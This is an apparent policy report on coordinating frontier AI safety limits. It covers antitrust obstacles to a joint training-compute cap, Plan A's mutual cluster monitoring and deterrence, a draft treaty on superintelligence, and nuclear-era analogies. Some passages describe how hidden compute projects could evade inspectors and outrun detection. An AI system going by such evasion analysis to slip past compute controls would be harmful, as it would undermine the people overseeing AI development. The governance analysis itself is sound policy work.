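Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade", which courts read as banning only unreasonable restraints. Some agreements are illegal per se, meaning a court presumes they are harmful and will not consider the companies' reasons. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as the usual examples. Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

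The Justice Department can bring both criminal and civil cases. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private parties can also sue, and a private party that wins normally collects three times its loss.

AI labs could cooperate in ways that carry very different risks:

| What the labs agree to do | Possible harm to competition | Likely test | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share safety findings | Small, if they leave out prices, plans and release dates | Rule of reason | Low |
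| Adopt a common safety standard | It may shut out products that do not meet it | Rule of reason | Moderate, and higher if rivals have no say |
| Limit training compute | New models arrive later or are less capable | Per se, if the limit is the whole agreement | High |
| Delay releases | Customers wait for products that are ready | Per se, if the delay is the whole agreement | High, with harm that is easy to show |

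Sharing findings has the best precedent. In 2014 the government told companies that exchanging technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes this guidance as a useful template for sharing warnings about weaknesses in AI models, but one that probably does not cover discussions of release dates, investment in training or the pace of development.

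### A joint cap on labs A, B and C

Suppose the three labs agree to train no model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and a customer sues. The case would probably turn on the following questions:

1. **Did the labs agree?** They signed a contract, so they did. If lab C voted against the cap, it had still agreed at entry to obey the vote. Acting through a joint body would not help much either. In 2010 the Supreme Court held that American football teams were still separate competitors when they licensed their logos through a company they owned together.
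2. **Which test applies?** The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could see such a cap as a plain restriction on output, which no safety argument would be likely to save. The labs would reply that the cap is a necessary part of a real joint project, with shared testing and an independent auditor. They could also point out, as Felstead does, that courts sometimes avoid the per se rule for arrangements they have little experience of.
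3. **Did the cap harm competition?** Under the rule of reason, the customer would have to show this, for example with evidence that better models arrived later.
4. **Did it also help competition?** The labs might argue that customers got more reliable products. The customer could answer that they could have achieved this with a milder agreement, such as joint testing.

A court might not count safety at the last step of the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, whose code forbade members to compete on price. The society had argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the court refused to accept that competition was itself unreasonable. One contributor to *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of unnamed antitrust experts by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, thinks this case arguably stops agencies and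 courts from weighing safety against competition at all. If that is right, the labs could lose even after persuading a court to use the rule of reason.

The antitrust risk also depends on how the labs arrange a pause. Felstead examines four versions of an earlier proposal by Alaga and Schuett, in which developers pause when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities. If each lab decides alone, there is no agreement, so the risk is low. A contract between labs to pause carries considerable risk. If each lab signs separately with the same auditor and promises to pause whenever any lab's model fails, the effect may still be a joint restriction, but the auditor's independence and objective tests would give the labs a better argument for being judged under the rule of reason. Labs do not violate antitrust law by obeying a law that requires them to pause.

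A fixed compute cap is harder to defend than a pause after a failed test, because it applies whether or not anyone has found a danger. Holland & Knight suggest that a court would view labs more favorably if they funded safety research together but each set their own timetables. That is sound legal advice, but labs that followed it would give up the shared limit that supporters of pacing want.

### Legal protection for a joint body

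The labs could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a planned arrangement. This process suits joint testing and information sharing. But the department can change its position, and the letter does not prevent a state or a customer from suing. Mondaq notes that courts may still find official guidance persuasive in those lawsuits.

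The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 gives joint research firmer protection. Courts must judge a qualifying venture by the rule of reason, and if its members notify the government, a successful plaintiff collects only the actual loss instead of three times that amount. The act covers experiments, testing and the exchange of research data, but excludes agreements that restrict the marketing, distribution or provision of members' products. Felstead thinks the act may therefore not cover development pauses. He suggests amending it to allow pauses that respond to a specific danger, have a time limit and are open to review.

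The act also protects organisations that develop standards, but not the companies that take part in those organisations. It might therefore protect SAFA but not its founders.

A voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act is the existing US route most likely to protect a cap. The president can invite companies to make one to help provide for national defence, and the agreement then gives them a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve the agreement's purpose. Officials oversee the meetings, and the agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it. In 2020 the government used this provision to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. A cap would be an odd use of an act meant mainly to secure supplies, and President Trump, who wants to win the AI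 race, seems unlikely to approve one.

Congress could also write a new exemption. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies exchange information about cyber threats, and Felstead describes a draft bill that would do something similar for risks from frontier AI. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports a July 2026 bill from Senators Banks and Schiff that would exempt AI labs that share threat information. Neither the 2015 act nor either bill clearly permits a cap.

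A law that imposed the cap itself, as Amodei's proposed speed limits might, would avoid the problem. But a state could not simply hand the decision to a board of AI companies. In 2015 the Supreme Court considered a North Carolina board, controlled by dentists, that had tried to drive cheaper teeth-whitening businesses out of the market. The Court held that the board was not immune from antitrust law because state officials had not actively supervised it.

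### Why a US waiver would not be enough in Europe

Article 101 of the EU treaty bans agreements between companies that have the object or effect of restricting competition. Its examples include agreements to "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment", which describes a training cap quite well. The ban also covers decisions by associations of companies, so it would apply to a joint body's votes as well as its founding contract. The authorities may not need to find a formal agreement. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports, in the context of pricing software, that an exchange of information can be enough.

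Unlike the US per se rule, Article 101 allows companies to seek an exemption for any kind of agreement. Labs A, B and C would have to prove that:

- their cap improves products or promotes technical or economic progress
- consumers get a fair share of the benefit
- the cap is no stricter than necessary
- substantial competition remains.

The last condition conflicts with the purpose of a joint body. A cap works best if every leading lab joins, but that may leave little competition in frontier training. The labs would still compete on price and on how well they used the permitted compute.

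The European Commission has already punished companies for agreeing to hold back technology. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in total because they and Daimler had agreed not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. It should help the labs' request for an exemption that they would be holding back something they consider dangerous, whereas the carmakers held back something that would have protected the public. The labs would still have to prove all four points.

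### The 2026 dispute over a waiver

In September Amodei wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* in The Indian Express. According to Business Today, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, soon replied that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google needed no waiver to work together on safety, which they had been doing for several weeks.

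The two companies may disagree less than this suggests. Lehane is probably right that most safety conversations are already legal. A waiver would matter more if the labs later agreed on limits. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by 7 October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. That is a much larger request than the one in Amodei's essay.

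Few antitrust experts supported the request for an antitrust exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving what he said was a personal opinion, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an exemption. Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, who led antitrust enforcement under President Biden, also see no need for one. Most of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's experts opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would help. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller likewise argues that existing law leaves the labs more room to coordinate than the debate suggests.

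The Justice Department has given the labs little guidance they could rely on. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reported that in April Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the department's antitrust division, was open to "creative solutions" but warned against unlawful collaboration. His successor, Stanley Woodward, said on 17 September that the administration was considering whether to update its guidance on cyber threats to cover AI. He offered to meet any frontier lab and said none had asked for a meeting, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

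On 3 December the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance on how prosecutors will judge companies' AI compliance programmes. Smalley's (2026) article on it, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, mentions no antitrust waiver. The antitrust agencies have had no general guidelines on cooperation between competitors since they withdrew the old ones in December 2024. According to *The “Safety” Cartel*, in the newsletter aicentral, they asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one by the summer.

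In September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, accusing them of agreeing to slow AI down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's about needing a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. The case looks weak so far, because companies may respond to one another's statements without making an agreement, and each can admit evaluators on its own. A signed cap would give future plaintiffs much better evidence of an agreement.

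### Whether a joint body would entrench its founders

Critics fear that the leading labs would use a joint body to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objects to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". Gomez competes with those companies and has his own interest in the matter, but some rules could indeed shut competitors out.

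A badly chosen cap could keep the leading labs ahead. Suppose lab A trained its best model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP before a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP took effect. A new developer, lab D, would have to match that model with at most a third of the compute. The labs could avoid this by setting the cap at the size of the largest completed run, so that lab D could catch up but nobody could train on more.

Compliance costs are a smaller problem if the threshold is high. A $20 million audit might ruin a start-up, but the three labs' original rule covers only jobs so large that renting the chips would cost over $13 million a day at the 2023 price. A company able to run such a job can afford the audit.

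Open-weight developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. They cannot then recall a model or monitor its use, so any standard that required either would exclude them, even unintentionally. 李 reports fears that SAFA could make it hard for these developers to take part in setting standards. A cap on training compute is fairer to them because it applies before a developer releases anything. There is a reasonable case for testing open-weight models more strictly, since nobody can undo a mistaken release, but companies that sell closed models should not decide how strictly.

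Control of the board is the most serious concern, because members have misused safety bodies before. In 1971 an executive of McDonnell & Miller, which dominated the market for a boiler safety device, was vice-chairman of the engineering society committee that interpreted the safety code. He and the committee's chairman helped produce a letter suggesting that a competitor's device was unsafe, and his company's sales staff showed the letter to customers. The Supreme Court held the society liable in 1982. Steel companies brought 230 people to a fire-safety association's annual meeting to vote against plastic pipes for electrical wiring. They won by 394 votes to 390, and in 1988 the Court ruled that they were not immune from antitrust liability.

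Independent directors, open membership and a right of appeal to an outsider would make such abuses harder. Barring each lab from voting on its own runs would not be enough, because some labs own stakes in others. Microsoft holds about 27% of OpenAI, aicentral reports, and Google owns a stake in Anthropic. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each had a vote, Google would have a financial interest in two of the three labs, its own and Anthropic.

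An independent board could still depend on the founders for money and technical advice. It would also make the body less attractive to a lab hoping to influence the rules. If the founders accepted an independent board anyway, and let newcomers join on the same terms, that would be fairly good evidence that they were not mainly trying to protect their lead.

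## Governments overseeing companies' clusters, and the case for common ownership

Developers that agree on a training cap among themselves risk an antitrust suit, but they can safely obey a cap that their governments impose. A government can also bind a developer that objects, such as Meta. But two governments that want limits on each other's companies have much the same problem as the developers. No regulator has authority over both, so each must check for itself that the other is keeping its word.

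### National regulators that check one another

The most detailed proposal of this kind is Plan A, which a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo published in July 2026. The AI Futures Project's announcement, *AI 2040*, calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the United States and China make a deal at the end of the 2020s that delays superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo's team estimates a 5 to 20% chance that something like it will happen, according to an interview with him (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

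*Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, describes how the governments would get control of the chips:

1. They tell the few companies that design and make AI chips to sell only to licensed customers, and auditors from both countries check the factories.
2. They trace existing chips through sales records and power consumption. The planners expect to find 98.5% of them.
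3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, called "whitesites", where the other country's auditors can inspect them. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek would go on training models and selling access to them. The US and Chinese governments would each regulate their own companies, with no global regulator, and each could check what the other's companies were doing. Models could not exceed a shared ceiling on capability, which both countries would raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s they would hold the ceiling at the level of the best human experts for about ten years and use systems at that level to work out how to make more capable ones safe.

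Companies would also have to publish how they train their models, though their customers' conversations would stay private. Most trade secrets would no longer exist, which would end disputes over them. A company would keep its chips, customers and revenue, but it would no longer control where its chips are, and it would lose any lead that depended on secret methods. Kokotajlo wants this because he thinks it would be terrible for a few companies to control the most capable AI, and he expects others to catch up once the research is public.

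Accounting for only 98.5% of each country's compute should worry China more than the United States, because the United States would have more compute left to hide. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, puts the United States' share of the world's compute before the deal at 80% and China's at 8%. If the total is 20 million H100-equivalents and each country hides 1.5% of its share, the United States would have 240,000 hidden H100-equivalents, which could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 12 days at 40% utilisation. China would have 24,000, which would need about 120 days. The planners calculate that a hidden project would take more than a decade to become decisive. That estimate would fail if someone discovered a much more efficient training method, which the hidden project could then use because the plan's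 publication rule would make it public.

### A deal without a decision procedure

Plan A explains in detail how each government would see what the other's clusters are doing, but not how the two would decide which uses to allow. In an example set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for models to keep learning after release. Chinese regulators think the method is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The dispute reaches the American president and Xi Jinping, who shout, threaten and bargain until Xi agrees to a ban that binds both countries.

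*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that this leaves out the main thing an international agreement should supply, which is a set of rules for settling disputes. Countries normally sign agreements so that rules replace contests of power, as members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) did when they accepted its dispute procedure. Kokotajlo replied that his team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better procedure. He thought that even case-by-case bargaining, with the research in public view, would be a significant improvement on the present. The critic answered that governments would refuse to sign, because each would be giving its greatest rival the power to cripple its economy without knowing how they would resolve a disagreement.

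The critic is right that this is a serious gap, but a voting rule could not fill it. In a body of two members, majority rule is the same as unanimity, and neither country would sign if the other had a tie-breaking vote. A powerful member can also disable an elaborate procedure. The WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges.

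Two governments can still agree beforehand on who establishes the facts and what happens while they argue. In the 2031 dispute, the United States would have got its way without threatening anyone if new training methods had stayed banned until both countries approved them, and China would have got its way if they had stayed legal until both countries banned them.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman doubts that better monitoring would make the deal last. Monitoring can show that a government has broken a promise, but it gives the government no reason to keep its promises once its leaders or its relative power change. He adds that governments would still have to trust the inspectors, the monitoring equipment and the rules of evidence, although Plan A's supporters describe the system as needing no trust.

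### The threat to disable each other's clusters

Plan A addresses this problem through a threat its planners call mutually assured compute destruction. In the version Forethought describes, the United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China can easily destroy them, and China puts its own in Canada. American chips also stop working unless they keep receiving encrypted messages from China, and Chinese chips need messages from the United States. These messages are the expiring permissions described earlier, with a rival government as the key holder. If one government breaks the deal, the other stops sending messages and destroys its rival's data centres. Each country keeps its pre-deal amount of compute in storage, out of the other's reach, so if the deal collapses, both should return to roughly where they started.

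They need the threat because the world would go on building chips during the pause. They most fear an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems quickly design more and more capable successors. They estimate that every tenfold increase in compute would make the explosion about five times faster.

| When the deal collapses | Compute compared with 2030 | Speed of an intelligence explosion | Time for one that would have taken a year |
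|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | The same | The same | One year |
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times | About 15 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 625 times | About 14 hours |

If inspectors took three days to notice a violation, they would have about 12 days left to respond in 2033, but in 2040 the explosion would be over before they noticed. The fivefold figure is a guess about systems nobody has built, so the exact times mean little, but it seems right that inspectors would have less time in later years. A cheating company could also start using every published method that governments had banned.

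Forethought's main worry is that no government would carry out the threat to destroy a cheat's data centres. Fear of retaliation, which deters nuclear powers from attacking each other, would here deter a country from punishing a cheat. If the United States broke the deal and China destroyed the American data centres, China would lose its own. China would also end up further behind. In 2040 it would have 20% of the world's compute to America's 35%, but once both were down to their stored chips, it would have 8% to America's 80%. Each country would also have to destroy the other's chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the economy, or the cheat could soon rebuild.

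Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could destroy the data centres automatically. That would remove the hesitation, but it would be reckless unless the evidence of a violation was very clear. The critic on LessWrong points out that radar can detect a missile launch, while detecting a dangerous AI project might depend on a panel of experts who often disagree.

The threat would also be very hard on the companies that own the clusters. Suppose labs A, B and C all have data centres in Mongolia, and lab C secretly breaks the rules with its government's help. China would destroy all three labs' chips, even though A and B had done nothing wrong. Private insurers would probably not cover this, since every policyholder would claim on the same day. The American government would have to promise compensation or force the companies to build there.

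Forethought would rather stop building chips and data centres first, and let AI improve slowly through better software. Governments could add hardware later if that proved safer, but they would be unlikely to agree to destroy hardware they already had. The drawbacks are that software leaks more easily to hidden projects, and that large models that reason in readable text are probably easier to control than smaller ones that do not. Plan A's planners take the risk of the deal collapsing seriously, and one of them, in *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, rates it as bigger and more neglected than the risk of hidden projects.

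### What the inspectors could read

Inspectors would monitor a cluster partly by tapping its optical cables. According to the LessWrong critique, this would give governments physical access, in readable form, to almost everything people did with AI. That would include the plans and strategies of businesses and politicians if they relied on AI as much as they do in the scenario.

Plan A would let some services keep no record of what users ask, but only on 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. Another 100 million could run with a partial privacy guarantee, and 100 billion with none. If companies used each full allowance, about one chip in a million would offer full privacy and one in a thousand partial privacy. The critic also found no mechanism to stop a government from ignoring these promises. The plan also bans further advanced open-weight models, so a company could not avoid the monitoring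 by running a recent model on its own machines.

Kokotajlo replied that surveillance would be worse without the plan, because fewer companies and countries would control advanced AI and the public would know less about it. He also said the plan would still work reasonably well without the ban on open weights and with far more private services. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* responds to a different fear, arguing that rules for chips like the H100, which costs about $40,000, would not apply to phones and laptops. That is true, but people would still use their phones to send questions to monitored data centres.

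The strength of this objection depends on how the taps work. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* treats the captured traffic as confidential, and a system that gives inspectors only hashes would reveal much less than one that lets them read messages. The objection is therefore stronger against Plan A than against joint oversight in general. A government that wanted to read the messages could still be tempted to replace the private taps with less private ones.

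### A treaty with a much lower limit

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter arrangement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, and they want to halt progress towards it for as long as safety requires, possibly decades. They acknowledge that governments currently lack the political will for this.

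Their draft treaty creates an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, and a Coalition Technical Body that tracks chips and coordinates inspections. The limits on training depend on its size:

- Below 10²² FLOP, a company needs no permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, it must show the technical body its code and data and use only training methods from an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing.
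- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal, apart from special exceptions. For further training of models that existed before the treaty, the limit is 10²³.

These limits are far below the 10²⁶ FLOP cap in the three-lab example. Lab C could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three and a half hours. Training DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the best models of mid-2025, took about three times that much compute.

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. These chips would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, at 50% utilisation and with low-precision numbers. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters, then update the register at least every 90 days. Scher and colleagues are unsure how easily governments could find clusters of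 1,000 H100-equivalents, and expect that clusters below 100 may be quite difficult to find.

The treaty also restricts research on better training methods, because such methods could make the chip limit useless. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the limit would have to drop from 16 H100s to about 1.8 after two years and 0.6 after three to have the same effect, and inspectors would soon have to monitor home computers.

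Under the treaty, large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership, and companies could still use them to run existing models. If a government moved a small cluster into a larger facility, the owner could keep using it remotely, much as cloud customers do now. But owners would lose most of their say over training. They would also have to give 14 days' notice before transferring chips and wait for approval, and they could destroy even broken chips only under supervision. In Schlager and Ostrom's terms, the treaty limits the rights of exclusion and alienation as well as management.

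| | Plan A | The draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the chips | Companies | Companies |
| Who approves a company's large training run | Its own country's regulator | American and Chinese inspectors together |
| Limit | A shared ceiling on capability, which rises over time | 10²⁴ FLOP, which the technical body can change subject to a veto |
| If the governments disagree | They bargain | A new run cannot start, and proposed rule changes usually fail |
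| Secrecy of training methods | Companies publish them | Inspectors see them under safeguards |

The draft treaty comes closer than Plan A to a working decision procedure, because it specifies what happens when the two countries disagree. In an emergency, its director-general can tighten a limit immediately for 30 days, after which the council has to approve the change. However, every council member can veto the technical body's decisions. On a literal reading, this includes an order to pause a run that has begun to look dangerous, so the United States and China could each veto a pause of their own country's runs. The treaty could fix this by letting either country's inspectors stop a run as well as refuse to let it start.

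### The 1946 argument against leaving ownership alone

A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that companies could keep their clusters under a deal like Plan A. The reader argued that a government would take over the AI companies if it believed superintelligence was that dangerous. Advisers to the US government reached a similar conclusion about atomic energy in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. They were a committee on international control, led by Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and a group of experts who advised it. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, led the experts, who included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer.

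The Acheson-Lilienthal report found "no prospect of security against atomic warfare" in a ban that relied only on inspection. It proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium supply and own the plants that could make material for bombs. Nations and companies could still do safer work, such as using radioactive isotopes in medicine. Its argument was roughly this:

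1. Peaceful and military atomic energy need the same materials and largely the same plants.
2. If nations own these plants, inspectors have to find a hidden purpose behind legal work, and the operators know more than they do.
3. Rivalry makes each nation suspect the others, and inspection alone cannot relieve the pressure to cheat.
4. If a common authority owns the plants, anyone else who runs one has obviously broken the rules, whatever the purpose.

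The claim about shared plants was right, and it applies even more strongly to AI. Centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and power-station fuel has already had most of the enrichment a bomb needs. An enrichment plant would still usually need weeks or months to produce enough for a bomb, whereas a cluster can switch from serving customers to training in hours. But the report was too confident about where to draw the line. It expected operators could make plutonium unsuitable for weapons by changing its mix of isotopes, but in 1962 the United States successfully tested a bomb made from what it called reactor-grade plutonium. A compute threshold can fail in the same way when training methods improve.

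The report was too pessimistic about inspectors. In 1992 the International Atomic Energy Agency analysed samples from North Korea and found evidence that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. But Iraq had run a secret weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War, partly at a site the agency inspected regularly. Inspectors were poor at finding undeclared work, though they checked declared material well, and from 1997 many states agreed to give them wider access.

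Inspectors of AI clusters would have some advantages over nuclear inspectors, because chips are easy to count and big clusters are hard to hide. But computation leaves no material to weigh or sample afterwards, and inspectors could have much less time to detect a violation. The International Atomic Energy Agency aims to notice within a month if enough separated plutonium for a bomb goes missing, while Lab A could pass the 10²⁶ FLOP cap in under six days.

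Rivalry has weakened nuclear inspection but not ended it. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites in June 2025. Still, nine countries have nuclear weapons today, fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared in 1963 might have them by the 1970s. Inspection is only part of the reason, since many countries also relied on an ally's weapons or gave in to American pressure.

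Whether this record is good enough for AI depends on how much damage one failure would do. Scher and colleagues compare the creation of a single superintelligence to a full-scale nuclear war, and write that it cannot be allowed to happen even once. For anyone who agrees, North Korea's bomb is a strong argument against relying on inspectors, while someone who expects a violation to cause serious but limited harm can reasonably accept a system that fails occasionally.

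Common ownership would make violations easier to spot, but a treaty can get much of that benefit without it. If the treaty requires all clusters above 16 H100-equivalents to be in declared facilities, any such cluster found elsewhere is a violation, whoever owns it. Common ownership mainly helps inside declared facilities, where the authority's own staff would choose and run the jobs. They would know what each computation was for, which power meters and network taps cannot show, and this would make automated research easier to detect.

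Ownership does not prevent a government from seizing a facility on its own territory, though. The report proposed spreading the plants among nations so that no country could gain a decisive advantage by seizing those within its borders. It also predicted that a seizure would give other nations a long warning, because bombs take time to build, but a government that seized an AI cluster could start a forbidden run the same day. The location of the chips and the ability to shut them down from outside would therefore matter more than who owned them.

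Nobody knows whether the Atomic Development Authority would have worked, because it was never created. Bernard Baruch presented a modified version of the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, with punishments that no country could veto. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on atomic weapons first, including the American ones, and the negotiations failed. Governments were willing to try inspection, which is partly why it has a mixed record.

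### Urenco, a company under three governments

Urenco, which enriches uranium for power stations, shows that governments can jointly supervise a dangerous business without running it. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed on the arrangement in the 1970 Treaty of Almelo. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of the company, and German energy companies own the rest. Urenco's managers run the plants and sell the fuel, while a Joint Committee of the three governments oversees the company and decides on matters such as security, safeguards and transfers of the technology. Each government has a veto.

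Private companies own part of Urenco, so government supervision does not depend on government ownership. The British government announced in 2013 that it planned to sell its third. The sale has not happened, but the treaty's controls would have continued under a new owner. A joint committee for AI could similarly supervise a few specified decisions, such as the largest training runs and the transfer of model weights, and leave the rest to the companies.

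The vetoes have caused delays. In the late 1970s, Dutch objections held up approval of a contract to supply Brazil, because the Dutch parliament wanted stronger guarantees about what would happen to the plutonium in the used fuel. Such a delay is tolerable for a fuel contract that takes years to fulfil, but AI developers would find it much harder to accept. A committee could reduce such delays by agreeing on general conditions beforehand and letting its staff apply them.

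Urenco also protects its technology from some of its own partners. When it built plants with or for others, it supplied centrifuges as a "black box" that the operators could use but not examine, much like the sealed processors that could one day guard AI chips. But the controls came too late to stop Abdul Qadeer Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor in the early 1970s. He took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, which used them in its weapons programme, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A committee that controls exports offers little protection against an employee who steals designs, and model weights are even easier to carry than centrifuge designs.

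Urenco is fairly good evidence that allies can share oversight of a company for decades, but weak evidence about whether the United States and China could. Its three governments cooperated closely on defence, and they made their agreement before the centrifuge business was valuable, much as the Wyoming oil firms agreed before anyone had found oil.

### One owner for the largest clusters

In 2025, Forethought researchers Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill proposed Intelsat as a model for a jointly owned AI project. Countries founded Intelsat in 1964 to own communications satellites together. Votes depended on investment, and the American member, a private company called Comsat, began with about 61% of the votes. Other countries accepted this because the United States had the best technology and because the first agreement was temporary. A permanent agreement reduced American control in 1973,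 and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

*AI 2027*, an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and others, describes a more abrupt centralisation. In the less disastrous of its two endings, the US president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the advanced AI projects of several companies and sell most of their chips to the leading developer, whose share of the world's compute rises from 20% to 50%. The writers did not recommend this ending, and in Plan A they prefer several companies at the frontier, in several countries.

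Putting the largest clusters under one owner would solve several problems with joint governance bodies. If labs A, B and C pooled their chips in exchange for shares, a lab that left could sell its shares but not take back its chips. No lab would need to inspect another's cluster, and the joint project would not need to hide its methods from any of the three, since none would be its rival.

But pooling the clusters would also concentrate the power to decide. The pooled cluster could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in under three days, twice as fast as lab A could alone. In *AI 2027*, a ten-person committee votes six to four on whether to slow down or race ahead, and humanity's survival depends on the result. In a 2024 essay, Forethought's researchers tentatively concluded that there should not be just one Western project, mainly because it would concentrate too much power. An international board would be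 safer than a single president or chief executive, but it would still have to control the project's managers, who would know far more about the models than the board did.

**Compensation** would be affordable for the chips alone. At Scher and colleagues' price, the three labs' chips would cost about $31 billion. The businesses that use them are worth far more, and investors valued Anthropic at $1.3 trillion. The US constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, but courts normally base the payment on the property's market value, not the owner's lost profits. They have sometimes required more when the government takes over a working business, as the Supreme Court did in 1949 for a laundry the army used during the Second World War. AI companies would fight hard for the larger payment.

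**A single point of failure** is harder to assess. If three labs each had an independent 10% chance of having their model weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 27%. A single project with the same level of protection would have a 10% chance, and it could afford better security. But a successful thief would get the best work of all three labs, and there would be no independent lab to notice that the project had misjudged its own model. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), which considers a project under the direct control of the US government, recommends keeping the option to abandon rapid development if it looks unsafe. Keeping that option may be difficult for an organisation whose budget and staff depend on continued development.

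The labs could reduce these dangers by combining common ownership with shared keys, held by several governments and outside experts. They could also transfer only some of their chips and keep the rest for customers, much as the 1946 report proposed leaving safer work to nations and companies. But if each lab transferred half, lab A would still have 250,000 chips, enough for 10²⁶ FLOP in less than 12 days, so the joint project would still need inspectors to check how lab A used them.
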